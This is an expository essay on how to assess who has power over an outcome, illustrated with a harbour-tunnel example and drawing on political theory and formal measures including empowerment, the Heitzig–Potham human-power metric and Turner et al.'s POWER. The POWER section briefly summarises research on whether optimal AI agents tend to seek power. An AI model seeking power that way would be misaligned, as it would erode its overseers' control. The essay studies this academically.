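# Cognitive Capability, Effective Agency, Ownership and Institutional Authority: Assessing Who Has the Power to Change an Outcome

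## What power is, and the four dimensions to be told apart

In social and political theory, power is an actor's capacity to affect an outcome, whether or not the actor uses it. The actor may be a person, a firm, a state or a machine. Scholars have argued for decades over how to define power and how to find out who has it, partly because people call an actor powerful for four different reasons: it is clever, it gets things done, it is rich, or it holds high office. These often go together, so they are easy to mistake for one thing.

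Suppose a city is boring a road tunnel under its harbour. A geologist who advised on the route has worked out from rock samples that it runs into weak ground, but nobody has to take her advice. A foreman runs the boring machine and keeps it going through breakdowns that most crews couldn't fix. A retired businessman owns the machine and has leased it to the contractor until March. A safety inspector can, by statute, order the work to stop. Which of them can stop the tunnel?

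The geologist cannot stop the work alone, because her finding changes nothing until somebody who can act believes it. The foreman can switch the machine off this afternoon, but the contractor has a relief crew and will restart it on Monday. The owner has title to the machine, which the tunnel cannot be dug without, but the lease bars him from taking it back before March, and after that the work stops only if the contractor cannot rent another. The inspector can put the contractor under a duty to stop today, which ends the work if the contractor obeys or if a court or the police make it obey. She is the most likely of the four to stop the work for long, but she cannot read rock samples and so has no reason of her own to sign the order.

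Each of them is strong in one dimension and has almost nothing in the others, which is rare in real people. The geologist has *cognitive capability*, which is how well a person or system can understand, predict, reason, invent and plan, whether or not it can act on the result. The foreman has *effective agency*, the capacity to turn a goal into sustained, successful action in the actual setting, with the tools, access and cooperation available there. He has a lot of agency for keeping a machine running and little for ending the project. The businessman has *ownership*, meaning legal title to a resource and the rights the law attaches to it. He lacks *control*, the practical ability to decide how people use the resource and to exclude them from it, which the contractor has for now. The inspector has *institutional authority*, a recognised position whose holder can change what others may do,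 must do or have a right to.

### Having power and using it

The inspector has her power even on days when she signs nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) gathers several statements of this idea. Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the "present means" to some future good. Hanna Pitkin traced the word to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, to be able. The sociologist Steven Lukes wrote in the second edition of *Power: A Radical View*, a book central to the modern debate, that power is a potentiality "that may never be actualized".

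Concluding that the inspector is powerless because she has never issued an order is the "exercise fallacy", a term that *On the Concept of Power* (Parietti, 2015) credits to the political theorist Peter Morriss. The mistake is easy to make because a capacity leaves no trace until somebody uses it, and the most secure power may need to be used least. A contractor who is certain that the inspector would sign a stop order will keep the tunnel props in good condition, so she will never need to sign one.

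The opposite mistake is to infer power from success. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They would all do so, but anyone who took this as evidence of his power would seem mad. A policeman who turns the traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers, because they would otherwise have gone straight on. Brian Barry, whose work Lukes and Haglund discuss in *Power and Luck* (2005), defined power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires, and luck as the probability of getting what one wants without trying. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

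Scholars disagree about how far the idea of luck extends. Keith Dowding, a political scientist who builds on Barry, holds that capitalists in a capitalist democracy are "systematically lucky" because governments serve their interests without being prompted. Lukes and Haglund reply that politicians' electoral prospects depend heavily on how businesses behave, so firms constrain governments just by operating as usual. They add that chance alone cannot explain a match between interests and outcomes that recurs year after year. An assessor who finds such a match in a particular case has good reason to look for power, but the match does not prove that power exists.

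Dahl also separated power from what it draws on. A full statement of the President's power over Congress would give its base (patronage, the veto, popularity with voters), the means by which he exploits the base (a promise, a threat), its scope (which acts of Congress he can affect) and its amount. Dahl expressed the amount as a probability, such as a nine in ten chance that promising a judgeship to five key senators will prevent an override of his veto. The base by itself is "inert, passive". Ownership is very often a base in this sense, and so is much knowledge.

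### Power to and power over

Under Dahl's definition, one person, A, has power over another, B, to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Max Weber had earlier defined power similarly, as the probability that an actor can carry out his will "despite resistance". Both describe *power over*, getting other people to act or refrain. *Power to* is the wider capacity to bring something about, which need not involve anybody else. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 2* (2013) quotes a passage saying that a man may have power to accomplish something by himself, and that this power is not relational at all. Dowding draws a similar line between "outcome power", the ability to help bring outcomes about, and "social power", the ability to do so by deliberately changing other people's incentives.

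Parietti, following Morriss, treats "power to" as the basic notion, since "power over" someone that was not power to do, obtain or prevent anything would not be power. Others, including Pitkin, hold that the two are different concepts and that no single account will cover both. Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, argues instead that they are two aspects of one concept of social power, because "power to" also refers to social relations. She uses one of Dowding's own definitions against him, which measures an actor's power by what he would get if he acted, whatever everyone else preferred. An actor who would succeed even against others' preferences can override them, she argues, and so already has social power.

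Pansardi's argument fits the tunnel better than the laboratory. The geologist can find the weak rock without overriding anyone, but nobody can halt a public project without changing what many people do. It therefore makes sense to begin with "power to", since an assessment is about a stated outcome, and to expect that most socially important outcomes will depend on "power over" somebody.

### Decisions, agendas and wants

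The exercise fallacy was at the centre of a long dispute in political science over who runs American cities. Sociologists repeatedly found a small elite in charge, while political scientists found power widely spread. In the best-known study of the second kind, *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl examined decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and counted the people whose proposals succeeded as the most influential. They were different people in each field, so Dahl concluded that no single elite governed the city.

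Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this method captured only one of two forms of power. A group can also exercise power by sustaining values and procedural rules that keep an issue from ever reaching a decision. Their strongest example comes from Dahl's own material. New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, worked alongside a citizens' body, the CAC, which neither initiated proposals nor vetoed his. Dahl took this as a sign that the CAC had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that it might equally have been so powerful that Lee "ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with". The record of decisions fits both readings, so choosing between them would require knowing what Lee would have proposed if the CAC had not existed.

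In 1974 Lukes added a third possibility, that the powerful may shape what other people want, so that no grievance arises and there is nothing to keep off the agenda. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013) quotes him asking whether the supreme exercise of power is not "to get others to have the desires you want them to have". This is much harder to test, because engineered contentment looks like any other contentment. People also limit their wishes to what seems feasible without anyone arranging it, and James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and similar regimes, argued that subordinates often only pretend to consent while secretly resisting. One of Lukes's own examples of this kind of power was the steelworkers of Gary, Indiana, who put up with badly polluted air. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, notes that Lukes kept assuming that cleaner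 air would not have led to job losses. If it would have, the workers may have understood their interests perfectly well.

In the 2005 edition, Lukes conceded that domination is only one kind of power, and that power over people can benefit them, as with seat-belt laws or teaching. Baldwin argues that Dahl's critics attacked one of six working measures of influence in *Who Governs?* and left Dahl's 1957 concept of power untouched, whereas the usual account is that they widened a narrow concept. The 1957 concept already covered agendas and wants, and Dahl had once calculated that one could distinguish some 14,000 types of influence.

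If Baldwin is right, and his textual case is good, the three "faces" of power are best treated as three places to look for evidence. In the harbour city, one would look for stop orders, for a shorter route that the contractor never submitted because it expected the inspector to refuse it, and for a public that has come to think of tunnels as a matter for engineers only.

### What a working definition can do

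Parietti thinks the debate about power covered how it works and who has it, but never said what it is. He argues that the standard definitions are circular, because "can" in them means "has the power to". With that substitution, Dahl's definition becomes "A has power over B to the extent that A has the power to get B to do something". Using "capacity", "ability" or "disposition" instead does not help, he argues, because nobody can explain those words without the idea of power. The definition of power as a capacity to make a difference to an outcome is open to the same charge.

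Parietti considers two obvious objections to the charge of circularity. The first is that every definition is circular in a sense, since it equates two things. He answers that "man is the rational animal" at least breaks a concept into components, while the usual definitions of power point to an instance of power and infer from it that power is present. The second is that people already understand power well enough to work with the concept, as they do with causation. He answers that a notion broad enough to cover the power of an engine misses what is distinctive about power among people, and that how political actors understand power affects what they do. Drawing on Hannah Arendt, he proposes that power is a category, the one that corresponds to possibility as opposed to necessity, and not an observable thing. This may not avoid the circularity, since it is hard to say what "possible" means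 without using "can" again.

The objection is sound as far as it goes, but the definition is still useful in practice. Parietti himself grants that the circular formula is a suitable empirical theory in condensed form, provided that its users already have the general concept. Assessors can use it to check whether the outcome would differ if the actor chose differently, and to exclude evidence of other things, such as the actor's fame or satisfaction with the result. Dahl expected no more from a definition. He wrote that we may never get through the swamp but "might someday get around it." He doubted that anyone would soon produce a single theory of power, and expected many theories of limited scope, each with a definition suited to its purpose.

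### Other ways of dividing power

Dividing power into four dimensions is an analytic choice, not an established finding. Its main practical merit is that each dimension calls for a different kind of evidence. We can assess cognitive capability by setting problems, effective agency by looking at what someone has done, ownership by checking registers and contracts, and institutional authority by reading statutes and observing how the people bound by them behave. Other writers have divided power differently, and their lists include things this one leaves out.

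Weber distinguished class (a person's position in the market) from status (social esteem) and party (any association that seeks influence over how an organisation or a state acts). The psychologists John French and Bertram Raven (1959) named five bases of power (reward, coercion, legitimacy, expertise and "referent" power, which comes from others liking or identifying with the person who holds it). The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, in *The Anatomy of Power* (1983), traced power to personality, property and organisation, and held that people use it to win submission by threatening pain, paying or persuading. Wentworth's *Three Notions of "Power"* separates dominance, bargaining power and getting what you want.

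Property and office appear on most of these lists in some form. Force is on three of them but is not one of the four dimensions. An assessment covers it first as a resource, since somebody controls the weapons or the guards and somebody has the agency to use them, and again as what backs authority when people disobey. Wentworth's example of dominance is Zhu Di, who ruled China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to him, and he often sent them home with gifts worth more than those they had brought. Wentworth infers that supremacy in a hierarchy did not give Zhu Di much bargaining power, and guesses that highly capable agents, such as future AI systems, would rely little on dominance. A reader's reply on the same page objects that dominance underlies law, taxation and defence and will therefore stay crucial. The reader has a point about any outcome that a state could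 block by force.

Trust and esteem are missing too. Expertise in French and Raven's sense works only on people who recognise it, so the geologist can be right and have no effect. Wentworth gives the example of Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer who infected his wife and children with cowpox in 1774 to protect them from smallpox, twenty years before Edward Jenner made the method popular. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year. Wentworth argues that the king's money could not save him because the few people who knew of a protection were lost among charlatans, and most people could not tell the difference. Jesty needed only knowledge, a cow and his household's cooperation to protect his family, but to protect a whole county he would have needed its people to believe him. Trust therefore belongs under effective agency, as part of the cooperation an actor can count on. It also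 matters for authority, which lasts only while people recognise the office.

Weber's concept of party and Galbraith's of organisation both involve people acting together, so an assessor has to ask whether the actor is an individual or a group. A thousand residents who each dislike the tunnel may have no power over it individually but a great deal as an association with a lawyer. The assessor has to decide whether the association exists, or could exist in time, before describing its agency. Lukes and Haglund warn against treating a failure to organise as merely a fact about the group, because others may have made organising harder. In the United States, for example, employers who break the law to keep a union out face only mild penalties.

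Ideology fits the four dimensions least well. The skill of persuading people can go under effective agency, but settled beliefs about what is normal or thinkable belong to no single actor, so an assessor will tend to treat them as fixed when asking what each party could change. That is reasonable when the outcome is a few weeks away. Over twenty years, the assessor can miss the most important actor this way, if a newspaper owner or a ministry formed those beliefs and could form others. Michel Foucault and his followers go further, arguing that power runs through whole systems of norms and makes people into the actors they are. A method that starts by identifying which actor can change an outcome excludes that view, and it will be weakest on the questions Foucault cared about most.

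## Stating the outcome and measuring who can change it

In the harbour city, the foreman can keep the boring machine idle over a weekend, the safety inspector can probably keep it idle for months, and the owner may be able to take it away in March. Each can "stop the tunnel" in a different sense, so who has the power to stop it depends on what counts as stopping. An assessment therefore starts by specifying the outcome, the period, the actors, and the conditions that stay fixed.

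The outcome should be an event that anyone could check afterwards, such as "the machine cuts no rock in February". "Control of the project" is too vague, because two people could watch the project all February and still disagree about who had control. The wording should also leave out the actor, since naming the inspector, as in "the inspector closes the site", prejudges the comparison.

The period matters because a longer one can include more actors. In February the lease prevents the owner from acting. If the period runs to the end of April, the comparison includes him, and if it runs for five years, it also includes every party that could win the next council election.

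Actors may be groups, and a group's power is not the sum of its members' powers. The geologist has a reason to stop the work and the inspector has the authority to stop it, but neither has both alone. An assessor who lists only individuals will miss this pair. The pair belongs on the list only if the two could find each other and agree within the period.

Of the conditions that assessors hold fixed, other people's responses are the easiest to get wrong. An assessor who assumes that everyone else will carry on as before will conclude that the foreman can stop the tunnel for good by staying at home. It is more realistic to hold fixed how the contractor would respond, which is by calling in the relief crew. Assessors can usually treat laws and prices as fixed over a month, but over ten years some actor may be able to change the law, and then they can no longer treat it as fixed.

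### Ability and ableness

Peter Morriss distinguishes *ability* from *ableness*, as Pansardi explains in a note to *Power to and power over*. Ability covers every outcome an actor could bring about if certain conditions occurred, while ableness covers only the outcomes the actor can bring about in the conditions that hold now. An actor may have either without using it, so this distinction is different from the one between having power and using it.

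The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) makes nearly the same distinction, using the example of a tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball. When she is miles from any court and has neither, she still has the general ability because she has trained, but she is in no position to serve.

Who has the most power to stop the tunnel depends on which of the two notions the assessor uses. In terms of ableness, the inspector ranks above the geologist and the owner in February. In terms of ability, the ranking depends on the conditions the assessor supposes. The geologist could stop the tunnel with one letter if the inspector trusted the geologist's judgement, and the owner could stop it with a lorry if the lease had expired. Almost anyone can do almost anything in suitable conditions, so a claim about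 ability is uninformative unless the assessor specifies those conditions.

Someone who wants the machine idle next month needs to know who has ableness. A legislator drafting a rule to last ten years needs to know who would become powerful if a lease lapsed or a government fell, which means assessing ability, specifying the conditions it depends on, and preferably judging how wide those conditions are. The philosopher Simon Kittle calls an ability global if the agent could exercise it across a wide range of circumstances, and local if the agent could exercise it only in a narrow range. The inspector's ability to stop the machine is global because the inspector could order a stop in most weeks of most years, while the foreman's is local because it lasts only until somebody replaces him.

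Kadri Vihvelin, whose work the encyclopedia also describes, separates narrow abilities, which depend only on the agent's internal makeup, from wide ones, which also depend on the surroundings. An exact duplicate of the inspector in another city would share all her narrow abilities but could not sign an order that bound anyone in the harbour. Ownership and institutional authority can therefore never be narrow. Cognitive capability is closer to being narrow, which is one reason people can test it in an examination room.

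Pansardi would drop the word "ableness" because it coincides with social power as she defines it. Without the word, an assessor would still have to say which conditions apply.

### Luck and the counterfactual test

An actor can be almost certain to get an outcome and still have hardly any power over it. Measuring that power means subtracting what Barry calls luck, the chance of getting the outcome without trying. Suppose the contractor is close to bankruptcy, so the machine has a 90 per cent chance of standing idle in February if the residents do nothing, and a protest would raise this to 92 per cent. The residents will very probably get what they want, but their protest would add only two percentage points to the chance. A bank that could raise the chance to 99 per cent by calling in a loan has more power over the outcome, even if it strongly wants the tunnel to succeed.

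That subtraction, called the *counterfactual test*, measures how much the probability of the outcome would change if the actor chose differently while the stated conditions stayed fixed.

Dowding's definition of power varies one of those conditions, what everybody else prefers. Consider a mayor whose motion to suspend the works will pass because most of the council happens to dislike the tunnel. Nobody else would have proposed it, so if the councillors' opinions are held fixed, her choice makes a suspension nearly certain instead of unlikely. But she would have failed if they had liked the tunnel, so she has little power on Dowding's definition. The councillors are unlikely to change their minds by February, so the assessor should keep their opinions fixed when judging whether she can suspend the works by then. The assessor should vary their opinions to find out whether she could still halt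 projects in five years' time.

A single success proves little under either version. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll one in what the philosopher Alfred Mele calls the simple sense, but an *intentional* ability requires some control over the result. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) likewise requires any measure of power to capture "steering, not luck". The measure must depend on whether the actor can make outcomes different, not on how valuable the reachable outcomes already are.

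The counterfactual test resembles the conditional analysis of ability, a much-criticised theory on which someone can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Both have problems with people who cannot bring themselves to try. An inspector who is terrified of the mayor would close the site if she signed the order, but she will never sign it. The assessor has to decide whether her fear is one of the fixed conditions, and should record the decision, because counting it as fixed moves her from the top of the list to the bottom.

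### Dahl's difference between two probabilities

Dahl put the test into numbers in 1957. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, a 1964 article by the political scientist William Riker, sets out the two conditional probabilities on which the measure rests. The amount of A's power over B, written M, is the difference between them:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

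Suppose the contractor would halt the boring for February with probability 0.85 if the inspector signed an order and 0.05 if she did not. Her M is the difference, 0.80. If publishing the geologist's finding would raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.10, the geologist's M is 0.05. M is zero when the act does not change the probability and negative when the act lowers it.

Dahl wanted to compare people with one another, and proposed ranking United States senators by their power over legislation on foreign policy and on tax and fiscal policy. The probabilities are easy to write down and hard to learn. A voting record shows how often a bill passed when a given senator backed it, but a senator with no influence who liked to join the winning side would have an excellent record. M measures power only if the two probabilities describe what A's act would cause. (Voting power indices use no such record,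 since they count the combinations of votes in which one vote would decide the result.)

The term for what happens when A does nothing can hide the influence of A's office. The contractor keeps the tunnel props sound because the inspector exists, so an order from her to keep them sound would change nothing, and her M for that outcome is close to zero. Her office makes the difference even when she gives no order. To measure that difference, an assessor has to compare the actual city with one that has no inspector.

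Backups have a similar effect. If the inspector and a court would each close the site whenever the other failed to, neither would change the outcome by holding back, so M is zero for both. Calculating M for the two together shows their joint power.

Calculating M also requires assuming that A can do w. The geologist would have an M of 0.80 for signing a stop order if she could sign one, but she can't. An assessor therefore has to use ableness to decide which acts go into the formula before assigning numbers to them.

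### Empowerment

Dahl's measure concerns one act and one response. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since built measures of an agent's whole position. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed one such measure, *empowerment*. The introductory paper *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later.

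In communication theory, channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that a line can carry. Here the world is the line, with the agent's action as the input and a later state as the output. The *mutual information* between them is how much an observer could infer about the action from the state. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, and channel capacity is its value for the mix of actions that makes it largest. The capacity is 0 bits if the actions do nothing, and log₂ N bits if the agent can set the world to any of N distinguishable states (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026). A lever with four positions that reliably produce four different results gives 2 bits, or 0 bits if its cable is cut.

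Empowerment measures only potential influence. The mix of actions that reaches the maximum is used for the calculation and does not predict what the agent will do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, where the one with a key has the higher "effective empowerment" even if it never leaves. An assessor who uses the measure must choose how far ahead to look and which features of the later state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the formula for one agent does not extend directly to several interacting agents. This is a serious drawback when the purpose is to compare rivals.

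The definition of empowerment does not refer to goals, so influence that is worthless to a person counts as much as any other. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has one of four possible goals and three time steps to reach it, and a robot can respond to her in two ways. In the first, the robot blocks every move towards a goal but lets her flip seven switches that do not affect any of the goals. She can flip one switch or none at each step, so 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories are possible and her empowerment is 9 bits. In the second, the switches do nothing but she can reach whichever goal she has with certainty. Only 13 histories are then possible (any of four goals reached at any of three steps, or none reached), so her empowerment is about 3.70 bits.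 Her empowerment is higher in the first case, even though she cannot reach any of the goals.

That case is contrived, but a milder disagreement also appears in random environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no influence could be wasted on outcomes that were never goals. In each environment, they ranked 50 positions by empowerment and again by a quantity that rises with goal attainment. The average Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

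### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built goals into the measure. They wanted to know whether highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power, and they defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. The *optimal value* of a state, V\*, is the total reward that the best possible plan would collect from there, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. POWER is an average of this over many goals:

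POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't control. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3.

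The result depends on which goals are averaged and how each is weighted. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in the dead-end state, the dead end has the most POWER. To address this, they prove that in environments with certain symmetries, one position has at least as much POWER as another under most distributions of goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* rejects distributions of goals on the grounds that they are the known weak point of theorems about power-seeking.

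*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a way to compare the power of two positions without weights. One position confers at least as much power as another if it makes available every lottery over outcomes that the other does. This method can't rank the positions when each offers a lottery the other lacks, which is normally the case with an owner and an official.

Optimal value also assumes an agent that finds the best plan for every goal, although an appendix to the paper relaxes this. POWER therefore measures how useful a position would be to a perfect planner, so a geologist and a small child at the same control panel have the same POWER.

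### The Heitzig–Potham metric

What a real person would manage from the same position is the subject of Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They want AI systems to act so as to increase human power, and so they need a measure that falls when people are confused or ill-informed. In their model, a goal g is a set of states that a person might want to reach. V(g) is the probability that she would reach it if she pursued it, given her limited knowledge and rationality and the behaviour of others. To get her power W in bits, they raise each V to an exponent ζ (zeta), add the results over all goals, and take the logarithm to base 2:

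W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

Let ζ = 2. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, and W is 1 bit. If she can only choose which of two coins to toss, and the four faces lead to four different outcomes, she has an even chance of getting any outcome she wants by picking the right coin. The sum is then 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and W is 0 bits. With ζ = 1, the sum for the coins would be 2, and W would be 1 bit, the same as for the certain outcomes. An exponent above 1 therefore expresses a preference for reliability, which Heitzig and Potham chose to give the AI system a reason to reduce uncertainty.

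The definitions give different results when applied to four small situations. For Dahl's M, the table compares the best and worst available acts for bringing about one reachable outcome. For POWER, each outcome lasts forever and has a random reward between 0 and 1.

| Situation | Dahl's M | Empowerment | POWER | W (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of two certain outcomes | 1 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
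| Choice of two coin tosses, four outcomes | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.62 | 0 bits |
| One certain outcome, no choice | 0 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Four equally likely outcomes, no choice | 0 | 0 bits | 0.50 | −2 bits |

The coins give her a full bit of empowerment because the outcome always reveals which coin she tossed. Her W is no higher than that of somebody with no choice and a certain result. But if only one of the four outcomes matters, her choice of coin can move its probability from 0 to 1/2, so an assessor would be wrong to call her powerless over it. W summarises how reliably she could get whatever she might want, so it is more useful when nobody knows yet which outcome will matter.

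V alone also doesn't distinguish power from luck. The residents who want the machine idle have a V of 0.92 for that goal, but they contribute only 0.02 of it. Adding the opposite goal to the list partly corrects this, because they have only a 10 per cent chance of keeping the machine running, and W comes to about −0.2 bits. For a single stated outcome, Dahl's difference is still the better measure.

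### How cognition enters

Heitzig and Potham model a person as acting partly from habit and partly by choice. When she chooses, she is more likely, but not certain, to pick a better option, and a parameter β sets how closely she approaches the best one. Her choices also depend on what she believes other people will do. She may be wrong about this, but V depends on what they are really likely to do.

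Suppose she faces k buttons, each of which satisfies a different goal. Leaving habit aside, she presses the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). Let β = 2 and ζ = 2. With 6 buttons, she succeeds about 60 per cent of the time and W is about 1.1 bits. With 50, her success rate drops to about 13 per cent and W to about −0.2 bits, while POWER rises from 0.86 to 0.98 because a perfect planner can take the best of 50 draws. Heitzig and Potham's general result is that W peaks at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is between 6 and 7 here.

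Because V combines the person with her circumstances, a low value may mean that her circumstances prevent the outcome or that she cannot work out how to achieve it. To tell these apart, an assessor can calculate V once for a perfect planner and once for the person as she is. The difference is how much better thinking or better information could raise V. It can be large, as an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues shows. A device gives a person a 0.9 probability of reaching whichever of two goals she pursues. If somebody swaps the connections and she carries on as before, her chance of reaching either goal drops to zero, although a person who knew of the swap could use the controls the other way round.

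V also depends on how other people and machines behave. Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot to increase the power of a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of the way, without being told where she wanted to go. Her W rose because she could reach more places. W would have risen less if the robot had been likely to lock the door again, so the stated conditions should include a helper's future behaviour.

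### The revision of August 2026

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) keeps the form of the formula but changes its foundations. W is now called I, and V becomes C, a discounted probability, so a goal that takes longer to reach counts for less. The earlier paper built a model of habits and imperfect choice into its equations. In the revision, the user supplies the model of human behaviour as a separate component, and the measure is only as good as that model.

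Heitzig and Potham now offer an argument for the exponent, ζ, based on axioms for adding up a person's capabilities. According to one of their seven axioms, reliability preference, moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Together with several of the others, this axiom implies that ζ must be greater than 1. The axioms don't require the value 2, which remains a recommendation. A reader who thinks that slim chances at many goals are worth as much as good chances at a few will reject reliability preference, and so won't be persuaded by the proof.

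A further rule, called coverage, requires every state to satisfy at least one possible goal. The person then always attains some goal, so her power can no longer be negative. If the state before the coin toss satisfies a fifth goal of its own, that goal adds 1 to the sum, and (leaving discounting aside) the two coin tosses score 1 bit instead of 0. The two certain outcomes still score higher, but their score also rises, to about 1.58 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, one of whom is Heitzig, drop the rule, and in their version a person who can reach no goal has a power of minus infinity. Two actors' scores are therefore comparable only if both come from the same version.

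In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring a group's collective power by its capability to attain collective goals, which would suit the geologist and the inspector. They acknowledge that they did not investigate how far one person can influence another's capabilities. The metric therefore measures how much a person could attain, but not how much of that someone else could take away, so it largely leaves out "power over".

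### Signs of a badly stated outcome

A badly stated outcome often becomes apparent when two careful assessors use the same facts but disagree about who has the most power to change it. In the harbour city, one names the foreman and the other names the inspector. They agree about the relief crew, the lease and the statute, so more evidence will not settle the disagreement. When they write down the outcome and the period, they find that one was thinking about Friday's shift and the other about the whole of February.

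If two assessors agree on the outcome, the period, the actors and the conditions but still disagree about who has more power, they should check that they have used the same measure. An assessor who measures empowerment in bits will call the person with seven useless switches powerful, while one who measures her chances of reaching a goal will not. If they have used the same measure, they disagree about the facts, perhaps about whether the contractor would obey an order, and can look for evidence on that point.

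A single assessor can also spot the problem. One sign is that nobody can estimate how likely the outcome would be if the actor did nothing, which leaves the counterfactual test without a baseline. Another is that the winner changes when the period shifts by a few days in which nothing relevant happens.

Some statements of an outcome combine two outcomes. In "Stop the tunnel without flooding it", for example, the inspector can stop the tunnelling, but only the foreman's crew can seal the rock face against the water. The assessor should state the two outcomes separately, find who can change each, and then ask whether those people could act together in time.

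## Assessing cognitive capability, and what it shows about power

The geologist in the harbour city is right about the weak ground, yet publishing her finding would barely change the chance that a machine will be idle in February. One case proves little about how closely thinking and power go together in general. To find out, an assessor first needs a measure of thinking that does not count what the thinker can do with the result.

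### Testing people and machines

Sweden has unusually full records of its powerful men's cognitive ability from before they had any power. Military service was compulsory there for decades, and nearly all men were tested for it at about 18. The four parts of the cognitive test covered inductive reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical comprehension (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018, *Are CEOs born leaders?*). The military put the results on a nine-point scale, on which a 5 covers the middle 20 per cent of men and a 9 the top 4 per cent. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, note that conscripts had a reason to try hard, because better results led to more rewarding postings.

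Psychologists also interviewed the conscripts and scored traits such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. Dal Bó and colleagues call the result a leadership score. Its correlation with the cognitive score is 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the two overlap but measure different things.

A general test taken at 18 is a poor guide to what somebody knows at 45. The geologist can read rock samples because she has spent years reading them. For a stated outcome, it is better to test the judgement that the outcome depends on. An assessor could ask her to write down where the machine will meet soft rock, then check her prediction over the next fifty metres. General scores are more useful when nobody yet knows which problems will come up.

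Researchers test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems whose answers a program or an expert can check. The score is usually the share of problems the system solves, compared with human performance. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay discussed below, gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where human efforts levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. In mathematics, AI systems have gone beyond tests with known answers. In 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

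An AI system's benchmark scores need more careful interpretation than human test scores. The system may have met the problems in its training data, and once the leading systems solve nearly all of them, the scores no longer distinguish those systems. In people, different mental abilities tend to rise and fall together, so a reasoning test predicts performance on tasks it does not contain. That pattern may not hold in machines. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. Benchmarks also don't measure whether a system has what it would need from others to act, such as a password, a budget or a signature. The length of task it can complete unaided, its time horizon, concerns its effective agency.

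### Definitions that already contain power

Some well-known definitions of intelligence make it impossible to ask whether intelligence leads to power. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions and drew one from what they had in common: "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

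If the environment is the world as it stands, this is nearly the same thing as *power to*. In his May 2026 essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Somebody then asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that the same definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Under this definition, the claim that intelligence brings power is empty, because no powerful but foolish person could be a counterexample.

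Legg and Hutter's mathematical version partly escapes the objection. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they score an agent π by adding up how well it does in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024. The agent carries nothing over from one environment to another, so Stalin's post as General Secretary would belong to one environment out of infinitely many and would hardly affect his score.

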